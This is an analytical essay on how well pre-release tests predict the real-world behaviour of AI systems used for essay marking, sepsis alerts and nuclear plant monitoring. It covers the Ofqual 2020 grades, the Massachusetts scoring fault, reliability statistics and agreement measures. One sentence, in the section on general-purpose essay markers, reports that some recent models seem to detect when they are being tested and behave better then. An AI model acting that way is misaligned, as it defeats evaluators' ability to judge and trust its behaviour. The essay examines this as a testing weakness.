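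Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Liability therefore works better where the law sets requirements before release, because victims can cite a breach of them. Supporters of light duties tend to treat liability and these requirements as substitutes.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It doesn't cover a lost university place. A student with a wrong mark would usually have to rely on national law on contracts, negligence or discrimination, and to prove much more. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims but withdrew it in 2025. (Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, who wrote earlier, cite it as a contrast with Korea.)

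The directive doesn't help much with reactors either, because it excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. These conventions generally make the plant's operator pay regardless of fault, often up to a limit, and protect its suppliers from claims. The operator has a strong reason to check protection software carefully, but the company that wrote it may have little to fear from a victim's lawsuit.

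### When nobody notices

The main objection is that monitoring, reporting and liability start working only when someone notices the harm. Teachers in Lowell, Massachusetts, spotted the wrong scores because they read their pupils' essays after getting preliminary results. If the state had released only the final marks, the fault might have lasted much longer.

Appeals are an unreliable way to detect faulty marking software. Suppose software wrongly fails 500 of 50,000 students, and one in ten of those 500 appeals successfully. The exam board would see 50 corrected marks spread over many schools, which it could easily mistake for ordinary human error. If examiners re-marked 1,500 random scripts instead, they would find about 15 wrong fails, and the board could estimate the true rate at between 0.6% and 1.6%. At €3 a script, this would cost €4,500. If the board did this before sending out results,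 it could also withhold them when something looked wrong.

Supporters of light duties could accept this check as monitoring. It is cheap and tests the version in use, and a small provider could leave it to its customers. It might well be enough for classroom quizzes, where a teacher reads many of the essays anyway. For a school-leaving exam, relying on it alone means using the first year's students to find faults. If the software wrongly failed 5% of them, or 2,500 people, the board could have discovered the problem beforehand by running the software on old exam scripts.

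Monitoring may not reveal that a reactor protection system is unreliable, because the system is so rarely needed. Suppose 100 reactors used the same software, each needed an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and the software failed once in every 100 demands, ten times the rate claimed for Sizewell B. The chance of seeing no failure in the first five years would still be 60%. An operator could learn more by running the software alongside the existing protection system without letting it control anything, but that would be a form of testing before use.

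Few supporters of light duties would want to replace nuclear licensing, and Korea's Act doesn't. Their case is stronger for AI that recommends maintenance on a plant's pumps or turbines. If its advice is poor, equipment breaks down more often. Engineers can see this in their records and go back to the old schedule, while the protection system guards against the worst outcomes. But someone has to compare the breakdowns with those of earlier years, and an operator that bought the software to save on staff may not have assigned anyone to do it.

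## Whether a test before release predicts behaviour in use

The better a test predicts what a system will do in use, the more people can rely on testing before release and the less they need checks afterwards. Even a large, well-designed and honestly run test can predict poorly if something changes between testing and use.

| What changes | Software that marks essays | Software that monitors a reactor |
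|---|---|---|
| **People or inputs** | More students write in a second language, or the topic is new | The plant's pumps are older than those in the training data |
| **Equipment or workflow** | Examiners have less time for the scripts that the software flags | Real sensors are noisier than simulated ones |
| **How people treat the output** | Examiners accept the software's marks without reading the essay | Operators ignore alarms after many false ones |
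| **Behaviour that adapts to the system** | Teachers coach students to write what the software rewards | Engineers neglect equipment that the software doesn't watch |
| **Rare events** | A student answers in an unusual form, such as a play | A fault occurs that no plant has had before |
| **The version** | The provider replaces the language model | A technician changes the alarm threshold |

The best-documented examples are failures, because people rarely investigate a system that seems to work. They are good evidence of how tests mislead, but not of how often they do.

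### How Ofqual tested England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual had to produce England's grades without them. It used a statistical model that few people would call AI today, but *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a 2021 review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, applies the lessons to AI as well. The case is especially useful because Ofqual published its tests in detail.

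According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. At A level, the main exams for university entry, these grades would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

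Ofqual's model first calculated how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. It started with the school's results from recent years (three years for A levels) and adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If a class was due two A*s, the top two students got them, whatever grades the teachers had suggested. Statistics can't reliably predict the results of very small groups, so for those Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight.

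Nobody sat the 2020 exams, so Ofqual had no real results to compare with the model's predictions. It tested the model by using data from before 2019 to predict the 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with the actual grades. Of the 11 versions Ofqual tried, the worst got 38% of A-level biology grades exactly right and the best about 66%. The version it chose was slightly less accurate than another in all eight subjects compared, but its errors depended less on the social make-up of a school.

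The chosen version did much better in some A-level subjects than in others:

| Subject | Students in the test | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Ofqual stressed in its summary that predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects. It left out schools and colleges with fewer than ten students in a subject, reasoning that the live version would treat small groups differently. With all schools and colleges included, the count falls to 41 in Ofqual's data.

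Accuracy "within one grade" also offers limited reassurance, because a university place can depend on a single grade. In mathematics, the model would have given about 33,000 of the students in the test a wrong grade, including about 3,300 who would have been off by two or more grades.

Ofqual replied that ordinary marking is inexact too. It had studied how often examiners' marks led to the same grade as a senior examiner's, and found a similar range across subjects. The comparison of error rates is fair, but students who disagree with an examiner can ask for their script to be read again. They can't do this with a predicted grade because there is no script.

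### What the 2019 test could not reproduce

Most importantly, the test left out the teachers' rankings. No teachers had ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the students' actual exam marks, which gave the model part of the answer it was supposed to predict. If the model correctly gives a class three A grades but the teacher has put the third- and fourth-best students in the wrong order, both get the wrong grade. The test couldn't detect such errors, and Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings.

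Some differences between the test and actual use may have made the model look less accurate than it was. The test left out the special rules for small groups, and including them might have improved the results. For GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, Ofqual often had fewer years of data for the test than it would have in 2020, and it estimated that this lowered the measured accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

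The test also did not measure how wrong grades would affect students. Under the original plan, they could sit an exam in the autumn and perhaps start university in January. But schools stayed closed longer than expected, and nobody arranged for late entry to university. By July the autumn exams were no longer a realistic remedy, so a wrong prediction would do more harm than Ofqual had assumed when it designed the model.

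### Why the government withdrew the grades

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Four days later, the government and Ofqual switched to the teachers' grades, though students could keep a calculated grade if it was higher.

In *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020), the government blamed anomalies that Ofqual "had not anticipated". But Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that Ofqual had known about at least one kind. Strong students at schools with weak past results could get grades that were too low, and Ofqual estimated that this affected about 0.2% of young people's grades. It couldn't tell in advance which of those grades to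 change, so it relied on appeals.

Taylor thought a better algorithm would not have saved the policy, and gave an example in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them do badly on the day and get a B. Under the policy, the model and the teachers' rankings determined which 200 got a B without sitting the exam. Even if the total was exactly right, each of those 200 would have good reason to feel cheated.

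Members of Parliament asked why Ofqual had not done a trial run with the 2020 data, since schools had to submit grades by 12 June, two months before results day. Ofqual answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and looked at anomalies throughout June. Its lawyers had advised that extra rules to correct them would be arbitrary. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the UK's exam regulators had mostly checked results in aggregate and that people had reviewed few individual results before release. It thought the public concern about large differences from teachers' grades was predictable.

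A trial run of Ofqual's 2020 grading model couldn't have measured its accuracy, because there were no true grades for that year. But it could have produced a list of individual results for people to examine, including those of strong students at weak schools. Even if Ofqual couldn't legally change those grades, it could have prepared the appeals before students saw their results.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that the model was less accurate in 2020 than in the test, and nobody will ever know whether it was. The test was better suited to choosing between 11 methods than to deciding whether the best one was good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that machine-learning research often has the same weakness. Researchers mostly compare models with each other, but the AI Act requires a provider to show that a system is accurate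 enough for its intended purpose.

### The Massachusetts scoring error

A test of the scoring model before release would probably have missed the temporary technical fault that gave about 1,400 Massachusetts essays the wrong scores in 2025.

According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, staff in Lowell checked the scores of three essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 when it deserved a 6. A teacher reported the problem in mid-July, and the state resolved it in early August.

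People had also scored 10% of the state's essays as a check. If the state chose these at random, about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores should have been among them. But 140 errors in a sample of 75,000 would hardly change the average agreement between software and human markers. An assistant superintendent in Lowell suggested that 10% might not be enough human scoring. It might have helped more to look at every essay in the sample where the software and the human marker disagreed widely, because a difference of opinion is unlikely to explain a 0 that should be a 6.

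The Massachusetts case shows that testing a model and checking a live scoring run are separate jobs. The provider can test the model months ahead, but someone has to check every scoring run before students get their marks.

### New essay topics and different writers

Most essay-marking software learns from essays that people have scored. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Texas trains its scoring engines on 3,000 human-scored essays. If the exam board sets a new topic, students' essays may contain arguments and vocabulary that were absent from the training essays.

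To study how well essay-marking software handles new topics, researchers often use a public collection of about 13,000 essays on eight topics, released for a competition called the Automated Student Assessment Prize. They train the software on seven of the topics and test it on the eighth. It generally agrees with human markers less than when it has already seen essays on the same topic. A provider that mixes all its essays together and sets some aside at random for testing will miss this drop, because every topic in the test will also be in the training data.

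Even when the topic stays the same, the gap between software and human scores can vary between groups of writers. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) studied software that scored essays from two large international tests. The software and human markers gave similar scores to most groups, but the software was more generous to test takers from China. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) gave more than 13,000 student essays to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model they had not trained for the task. It marked more harshly than people did, and the gap was largest for Asian American students.

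These results concern different software and different groups, and GPT-4o is no longer a current model, so they don't point to one bias that every system shares. They show why an average from one population can't be applied to another with a different mix of writers. Suppose software wrongly fails 1% of first-language writers and 4% of second-language writers. If second-language writers make up 10% of the students in the test, the overall rate is 1.3%. In a city where they make up half, the same software would wrongly fail 2.5% of students.

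The same change can also leave examiners with more flagged scripts than they expected. New Hampshire usually sends 15% to 25% of essays to human markers, some because the response is unusual (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*).

### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-measured gaps between a developer's results and results elsewhere comes from medicine. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

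In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

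The practical results were worse than one might expect from that number. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model would have raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight would have been correct. Doctors who receive so many false alerts may soon stop reading them, which would reduce the model's benefit further.

The problem arose despite Epic's large data set, partly because Epic and the University of Michigan counted different things as sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition it considered more meaningful to doctors and patients. The drop to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital and a new definition,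 and the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

Exam boards could make the same mistake with essay-marking software. A provider might define the correct mark as the average of the marks given by two people working quickly, while the board wants the mark a senior examiner would give. The software could then do well in the provider's test and badly by the board's standard, even if the students and essays stayed the same.

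*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study, gives another reason to distrust the headline figure. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the study counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before doctors ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which made it look accurate late in the stay, when its advice was least useful.

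Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The figures from Michigan describe the original version, so they don't show how well the new one performs. But Epic's advice suggests that the company no longer expected the results of one test to hold for every hospital.

### From a simulator to a real plant

AI that looks for anomalies in a nuclear plant has to learn about faults that hardly ever happen, so developers often rely on simulators. According to the 2021 study for ONR, training data should contain the same types of cases as the real task, in about the same proportions. A simulator can produce thousands of examples of a pump failure, but they don't show how often pumps fail at a particular plant, and they may be too similar to one another.

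Real plants also have worn parts, drifting sensors and maintenance work that a simulator may leave out. Suppose a detector checks the plant once a minute, and in simulated normal operation it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or about once a week. If noisier sensors in the real plant raise the rate to one in 1,000, operators will get more than one false alarm a day. The detector would still be right in 99.9% of checks during normal operation, but the operators might well switch it off.

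Overall accuracy hides this problem when the event is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. An app that always answered "no" could score about as well, because so few people have melanoma. A monitor in an industrial plant that never raised an alarm would score even higher, because faults are present for only a tiny part of the plant's life.

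Running the detector on live plant data without acting on its output would soon show how often it raises false alarms, but would show much less about how often it misses faults. If only two real faults occurred in five years and the detector caught both, its true detection rate could still be as low as 22%. Engineers can add simulated faults to recordings of real plant data so the noise is realistic, but the faults are still artificial.

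There is little public evidence on how much an AI system's performance drops between a simulator and a nuclear plant, and nobody can yet give a typical figure. The concern that it will drop rests mainly on how these systems learn and on experience in fields such as medicine. A nuclear regulator still has good reason to ask for plant data before it accepts a developer's simulator results.

### People who adapt to the system

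Examiners may behave differently in a trial than in a busy exam season. Suppose the software makes 500 wrong pass-or-fail decisions on scripts that examiners review. In a trial, alert examiners correct 400 of them and leave 100. After two years without incident, they may trust the software more and correct only 250. The number of wrong results would then rise from 100 to 250, although the software hasn't changed.

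David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy, described a similar worry about Texas to The Austin Chronicle: "People stop checking." This is one expert's prediction. Exam boards could measure whether this happens by planting wrong scores during live marking as well as before the system's release, as long as they removed them before students got their results.

Students and teachers also adapt to essay-scoring software. Good writers tend to write more, so the software may learn to reward length. This works reasonably well in a test before release, because students have no reason to pad their essays. Once teachers notice that long essays score well, weaker students will write longer ones, and length will be a weaker sign of quality. The provider can test the software on padded essays, just as it can test the tricks that Dong and Darr warned might manipulate New Zealand's screening model.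 But it can only test the tricks it thinks of, and thousands of students have a strong incentive to find others.

This problem is smaller for plant monitoring, because a reactor's behaviour doesn't depend on how it is scored. It still arises because people run the plant, and engineers who trust a detector to spot worn bearings may inspect them less often. A fault that the detector misses will then last longer than it did when the developer collected the data.

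### Essay markers built on general-purpose models

A company can quickly build an essay marker by giving a general-purpose language model the marking criteria and asking it to score each essay. But seemingly trivial choices can change the marks, such as reordering the criteria, adding an example essay or asking for an explanation before the score. The marks can also depend on a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary at random. With some settings, the same essay may get a 2 the first time it is marked and a 3 the next.

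A test result applies only to the whole configuration tested, including the instructions given to the software. If an exam board validates marking software and then rewrites one paragraph of the instructions, the change may be harmless, but the old test can't show that. The board could re-mark old scripts with the new instructions, as it would after a model update. Marking some of them several times with the same instructions would show how much of any difference in marks was random.

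A test may also fail to predict behaviour in use because testers and users often access the model differently. Testers often work through a developer interface, which lets them choose the instructions and submit thousands of essays automatically. A teacher may use the same company's consumer product, which can add hidden instructions, safety filters, web search or a memory of earlier conversations. The two can give different answers even if they run the same model under the same name. If a school intends to use the consumer product, testing through the developer interface is mainly useful for finding problems to check for in that product.

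The company may also update the model after the test. The 2021 study for ONR mostly assumed that a system stops learning before release, because one that keeps learning could become unsafe. An online model can change without learning from its users, because the company can replace it. Providers can reduce this risk by keeping to one version, but companies eventually withdraw old models.

Some recent models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, which could make them behave better in tests than in use. This is less of a worry for essay marking, where testers can use ordinary essays that look just like those the system will mark in use.

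### Which test results carry over

Test results probably carry over best when a system repeats one narrow task on similar inputs and someone soon learns the right answer. New Zealand's essay marker is a favourable case because it marks one assessment for one country's students. Examiners also mark thousands of the same scripts in each round, so NZQA has a good chance of noticing if the system's accuracy drops.

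Tests also predict behaviour in use well for software with written rules and measurable inputs, provided that engineers have connected it properly and simulated the right faults. For a learned component in the same plant, tests may predict behaviour well in normal operation, where there is plenty of data. There is little basis for judging whether they do so in rare accidents.

A test before release predicts behaviour in use less well when the software moves to a new exam, hospital or plant, and even less well if the new users define a correct answer differently. If a company sells an essay marker for "secondary-school writing", its average error rate is likely to be a rough guide at best to its error rate at any particular school.

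Systems that advise people are the hardest to judge by testing the software alone. An accurate sepsis alert does not help a patient if the doctor has learned to ignore it, and a mediocre essay-marking system may be acceptable if examiners correct its mistakes. In both cases the provider needs to test people and software together, most directly through a trial where the system will be used.

Systems that are used only once pose a separate problem because their method can't be corrected for the next use. Ofqual, for example, had one chance to award the 2020 grades. When a system will make many important decisions at once, people should check the actual results before they are released, however good the earlier test was.

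### Evidence that would settle the question

Published comparisons of results before release and in use would show how much they usually differ. A useful comparison would need the same measure and the same definition of a correct answer both times. It would also need a random sample of live cases, a record of the exact version and settings, and separate figures for important groups. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether the software had become worse, the cases had changed or someone had counted differently.

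Comparisons of test results with behaviour in use would have to include systems that nobody has complained about. Suppose 30 exam boards each used software that had wrongly failed 2% of students in the provider's test. If 27 of them found a rate between 1.5% and 2.5% in use, governments could put a lot of trust in the provider's test. If ten found more than 5%, the case for testing at each board would be much stronger.

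Once the AI Act's high-risk duties start, the public EU database should show most systems' declared accuracy, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish their accuracy in live use. Exam boards could provide that figure by re-marking a random sample of scripts every year and publishing the results.

Hospitals could do the same for alerts, although they would have to agree on what counts as a case and how early a warning must come to help. Nuclear plant operators could share the false-alarm rates of detectors that run silently on plant data, alongside the rates the detectors' developers found in simulators. Faults are so rare that even pooled records from many plants would take years to show how many the detectors miss.

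## How much testing is enough, and what counts as a pass

Testers have to decide how many cases to try and how many errors to accept. A reactor's protection system should pass every test, and a short formula gives the number of tests it needs. Essay-marking software will always make some errors, so someone also has to judge which errors matter most and how many are tolerable.

### The failure-free test

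Suppose protection software fails with probability p each time the reactor needs it. If one test doesn't affect another, the software passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A regulator can make n so large that software with a failure probability of p or more would pass at most 1% of the time. A run without failures then gives 99% confidence that the true probability is below p. For any confidence level C, the rule is:

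n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C at 0.99 and p at 0.001, the right-hand side is 4,602.9, so the software has to pass 4,603 tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Showing that a system fails ten times less often takes about ten times as many tests. In a 1997 report, Finland's nuclear regulator STUK quoted a national requirement that a reactor's emergency shutdown fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". If that means 99% confidence, and each simulated emergency takes ten minutes, a single test rig would need almost nine years to run enough tests.

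The test can also reject good software. Software that fails once in 10,000 demands has a tenth of the target failure rate of one in 1,000, but it still has a 37% chance of failing at least one of the 4,603 tests.

### After a failure

Restarting the whole series after each failure and fix can be too lenient, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. An early failure suggests that the software is poor, and starting again ignores that evidence. A company that can restart as often as it likes will eventually pass with almost any software. If its software fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and its fixes achieve nothing, the company has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

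Littlewood and Wright's own rule keeps count of the failures. They treat every failure probability as equally likely before testing, and update this belief with Bayes' theorem as results come in. For 99% confidence in a rate below one in 1,000, the totals are:

| Failures so far | Total tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |

Software that first fails on its 1,000th test must therefore pass another 5,635, more than the original requirement. If it first fails on its 4,602nd, it must pass another 2,033.

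The rule gives the new version credit for tests that the old version passed. This is reasonable for a small correction to conventional software, although Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that they don't account for the possibility that a fix introduces a serious new fault. It is much less reasonable for a learned system, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input. After retraining, a cautious regulator could require the full number of tests again, or the number given by Littlewood and Wright's rule if that is larger.

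### What the formula assumes

Testers have to draw their cases from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system will encounter in use. Under the strict definition in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a case must be exactly as likely to come up in the test as in real operation. Suppose 1% of real emergencies are of a kind that the simulator never produces, and the software misses all of them. The software could pass all 4,603 tests and still fail once in 100 demands.

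Testers must also recognise every failure. If their checking program misses half of the failures, 4,603 clean results rule out a failure rate of one in 500, but not one in 1,000. And the system has to stay the same, because the results are evidence only about the version tested.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that this assumption can make assessments "extremely optimistic". In its model, one failure can make the next more likely. Software that fails on 1% of demands, ten times the target rate, has practically no chance of passing 4,603 tests if its failures are independent. But if each failure has a 99% chance of being followed by another, the failures come in runs of about 100, separated by long stretches without failures, and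 the same software passes about 62% of the time.

Independence is fairly plausible for a protection system that resets after each trip. It is less plausible for exam marking, where a technical fault can spoil a whole batch of scripts, as apparently happened in Massachusetts. A provider would learn more about such faults by scoring 3,000 scripts in 30 separate runs than in one.

### How far testing can go

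Even with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the chance of a failure in use can be higher than 1%. Littlewood and Wright suggest estimating the probability that the system will handle a given number of future demands without failing. Under their starting assumption, software that has passed n tests gets through the next m demands with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 tests without a failure, it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. One reactor that needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years would take 460 years to place 46 demands on the software, but 100 such reactors running the same software would together take less than five.

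Testing alone soon becomes impractical for much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls. An assessor who has seen the software run for 1,000 hours without failure, and has no other evidence, can give it only even odds of running another 1,000. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours, but the assessor would need to see the software run for a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of running another billion.

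Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average to see the first failure. They allowed one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system needs to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected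 test time falls to 16 days. Reactor protection has some of this advantage because real emergencies are rare, but simulating one properly takes longer than a tenth of a second.

An assessor can claim more by adding other evidence, such as the developers' record, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a good record usually adds less than people expect. If a company's last five products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the sixth will meet it is only six in seven. They conclude that engineers should avoid designs that depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time likewise told assessors never to assume a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

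Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini stood by the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but objected to readers who had turned it into a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They pointed out that doubts then shift from the number of tests to the test equipment and whether it recognises a wrong response. They also noted that a reactor proposed for Britain needed a protection system that failed no more than once in a billion demands. At ten minutes a test, one test rig would need about 88,000 years to demonstrate that reliability with 99% confidence.

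### Bayesian replies

Later researchers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from feasible tests without letting an assessor's optimism decide the result. An ordinary Bayesian assessment requires the assessor to say at the start how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people can do honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever starting belief consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable result. Salako and Zhao applied this to doubts about independence, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

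A different argument uses the chance that software contains no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) multiplies the probability that a program is faulty by the probability that it fails if it is faulty. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, the probability of failure on any one demand is one in 10,000. This could help with a short program that engineers can check line by line, but it offers little for a learned system, because hardly anyone could justify 90% confidence that a large neural network never gives a wrong output.

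These methods express uncertainty more accurately, but they can't make up for missing evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Right once and right every time

A low error rate can still cause many errors if people use a system often. Butler and Finelli give the chance of at least one failure in n uses as 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where p is the chance of failure in each use. If software marks 99.9% of scripts correctly, a class of 30 has about a 3% chance of getting at least one wrong mark, and an exam with 50,000 candidates will have about 50 wrong marks. If 100 reactors each need an emergency shutdown once in ten years, and their software fails to trigger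 one in 1,000 of these shutdowns, there is a one-in-three chance that over 40 years at least one reactor will have to rely on its other protection.

A student may also receive several scores from the same software. In New Zealand each student gets eight, and in the May 2026 round each score exactly matched the human marker's score in 79.6% of the scripts that people also marked. If the errors were independent, all eight scores would match for 16% of those students. The real share is probably higher, because an essay that is hard to score for language may also be hard to score for structure.

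*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 general-purpose models. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

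The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter consistency measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on consistency.

If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An exam board that has its software mark the same essays several times would find the unstable scores, but it would need human markers to find the essays that the software always misjudges.

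Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The figures therefore don't measure how often these models would mark an essay wrongly. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, but none answered the same question twice, so their consistency is unknown.

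### Agreement between two markers

The most common measure of how well software agrees with human markers is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the difference between two scores, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

Suppose an examiner and a program each score 100 essays from 1 to 3:

| | Software: 1 | Software: 2 | Software: 3 | Total |
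|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Examiner: 1** | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| **Examiner: 2** | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| **Examiner: 3** | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The two sets of scores differ by one point on 20 essays, so the squared differences add up to 20. If the program had given out the same numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s at random, on average 50 essays would differ by one point and 12 by two, and the squared differences would add up to 50 + (12 × 4) = 98. Kappa is 1 − 20/98, or about 0.80.

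Now suppose we multiply every number in this table by nine, so that it describes 900 first-language writers. The exam also has 100 second-language writers of the same ability, but the software scores 40 of them a point too low and none a point too high. Half of those 40 deserved a 2, which is the pass mark.

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact agreement** | 80% | 60% | 78% |
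| **Quadratic weighted kappa** | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| **Average software score minus examiner's** | 0 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| **Students wrongly failed** | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |

The overall kappa falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, although second-language writers are four times as likely to be wrongly failed. A board that checked only the overall kappa would probably miss the problem.

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, published the best-known thresholds for exam-marking software in 2012. They recommended that agreement between software and human markers, measured by kappa, be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. The average software score should differ from the average human score by at most 0.15 standard deviations overall and 0.10 for any group. These are only guidelines. Other researchers and testing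 companies have used them widely, but it is unclear how many exam boards apply all four today.

In the example, the software passes the overall checks, with a kappa of 0.78 and an average difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. It clearly fails the group check, because it scores second-language writers about 0.6 standard deviations too low. The group threshold is therefore the most important of the four for detecting bias.

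A fixed kappa requirement is also harder to meet on some exams than on others. If 80 of the 100 students deserved a 2, ten deserved a 1 and ten deserved a 3, a program could still agree exactly with the examiner on 80 essays and be one point off on 20. Its kappa would be only 0.50, because chance would produce fewer large errors. A board could wrongly conclude that the software had become worse when the students' scores had become more alike.

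### Enough essays from each group

Checking groups separately takes far more essays than checking an average. Suppose software makes wrong pass-or-fail decisions for 10% of one group and 12% of another. A common convention is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and to want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of essays needed from each group is then approximately:

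n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen risks. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 essays in each group. If one group makes up 5% of candidates, a random sample would need almost 77,000 essays to include 3,840 from that group. A provider that collected equal numbers from both groups would need only 7,680 in total. Having two examiners mark each essay, at €3 per marking, would cost about €46,000.

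Larger gaps take far fewer essays to detect. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 essays in each group, and telling 10% from 20% takes about 200. A provider with a limited budget could therefore test many groups for severe bias or a few groups for moderate bias.

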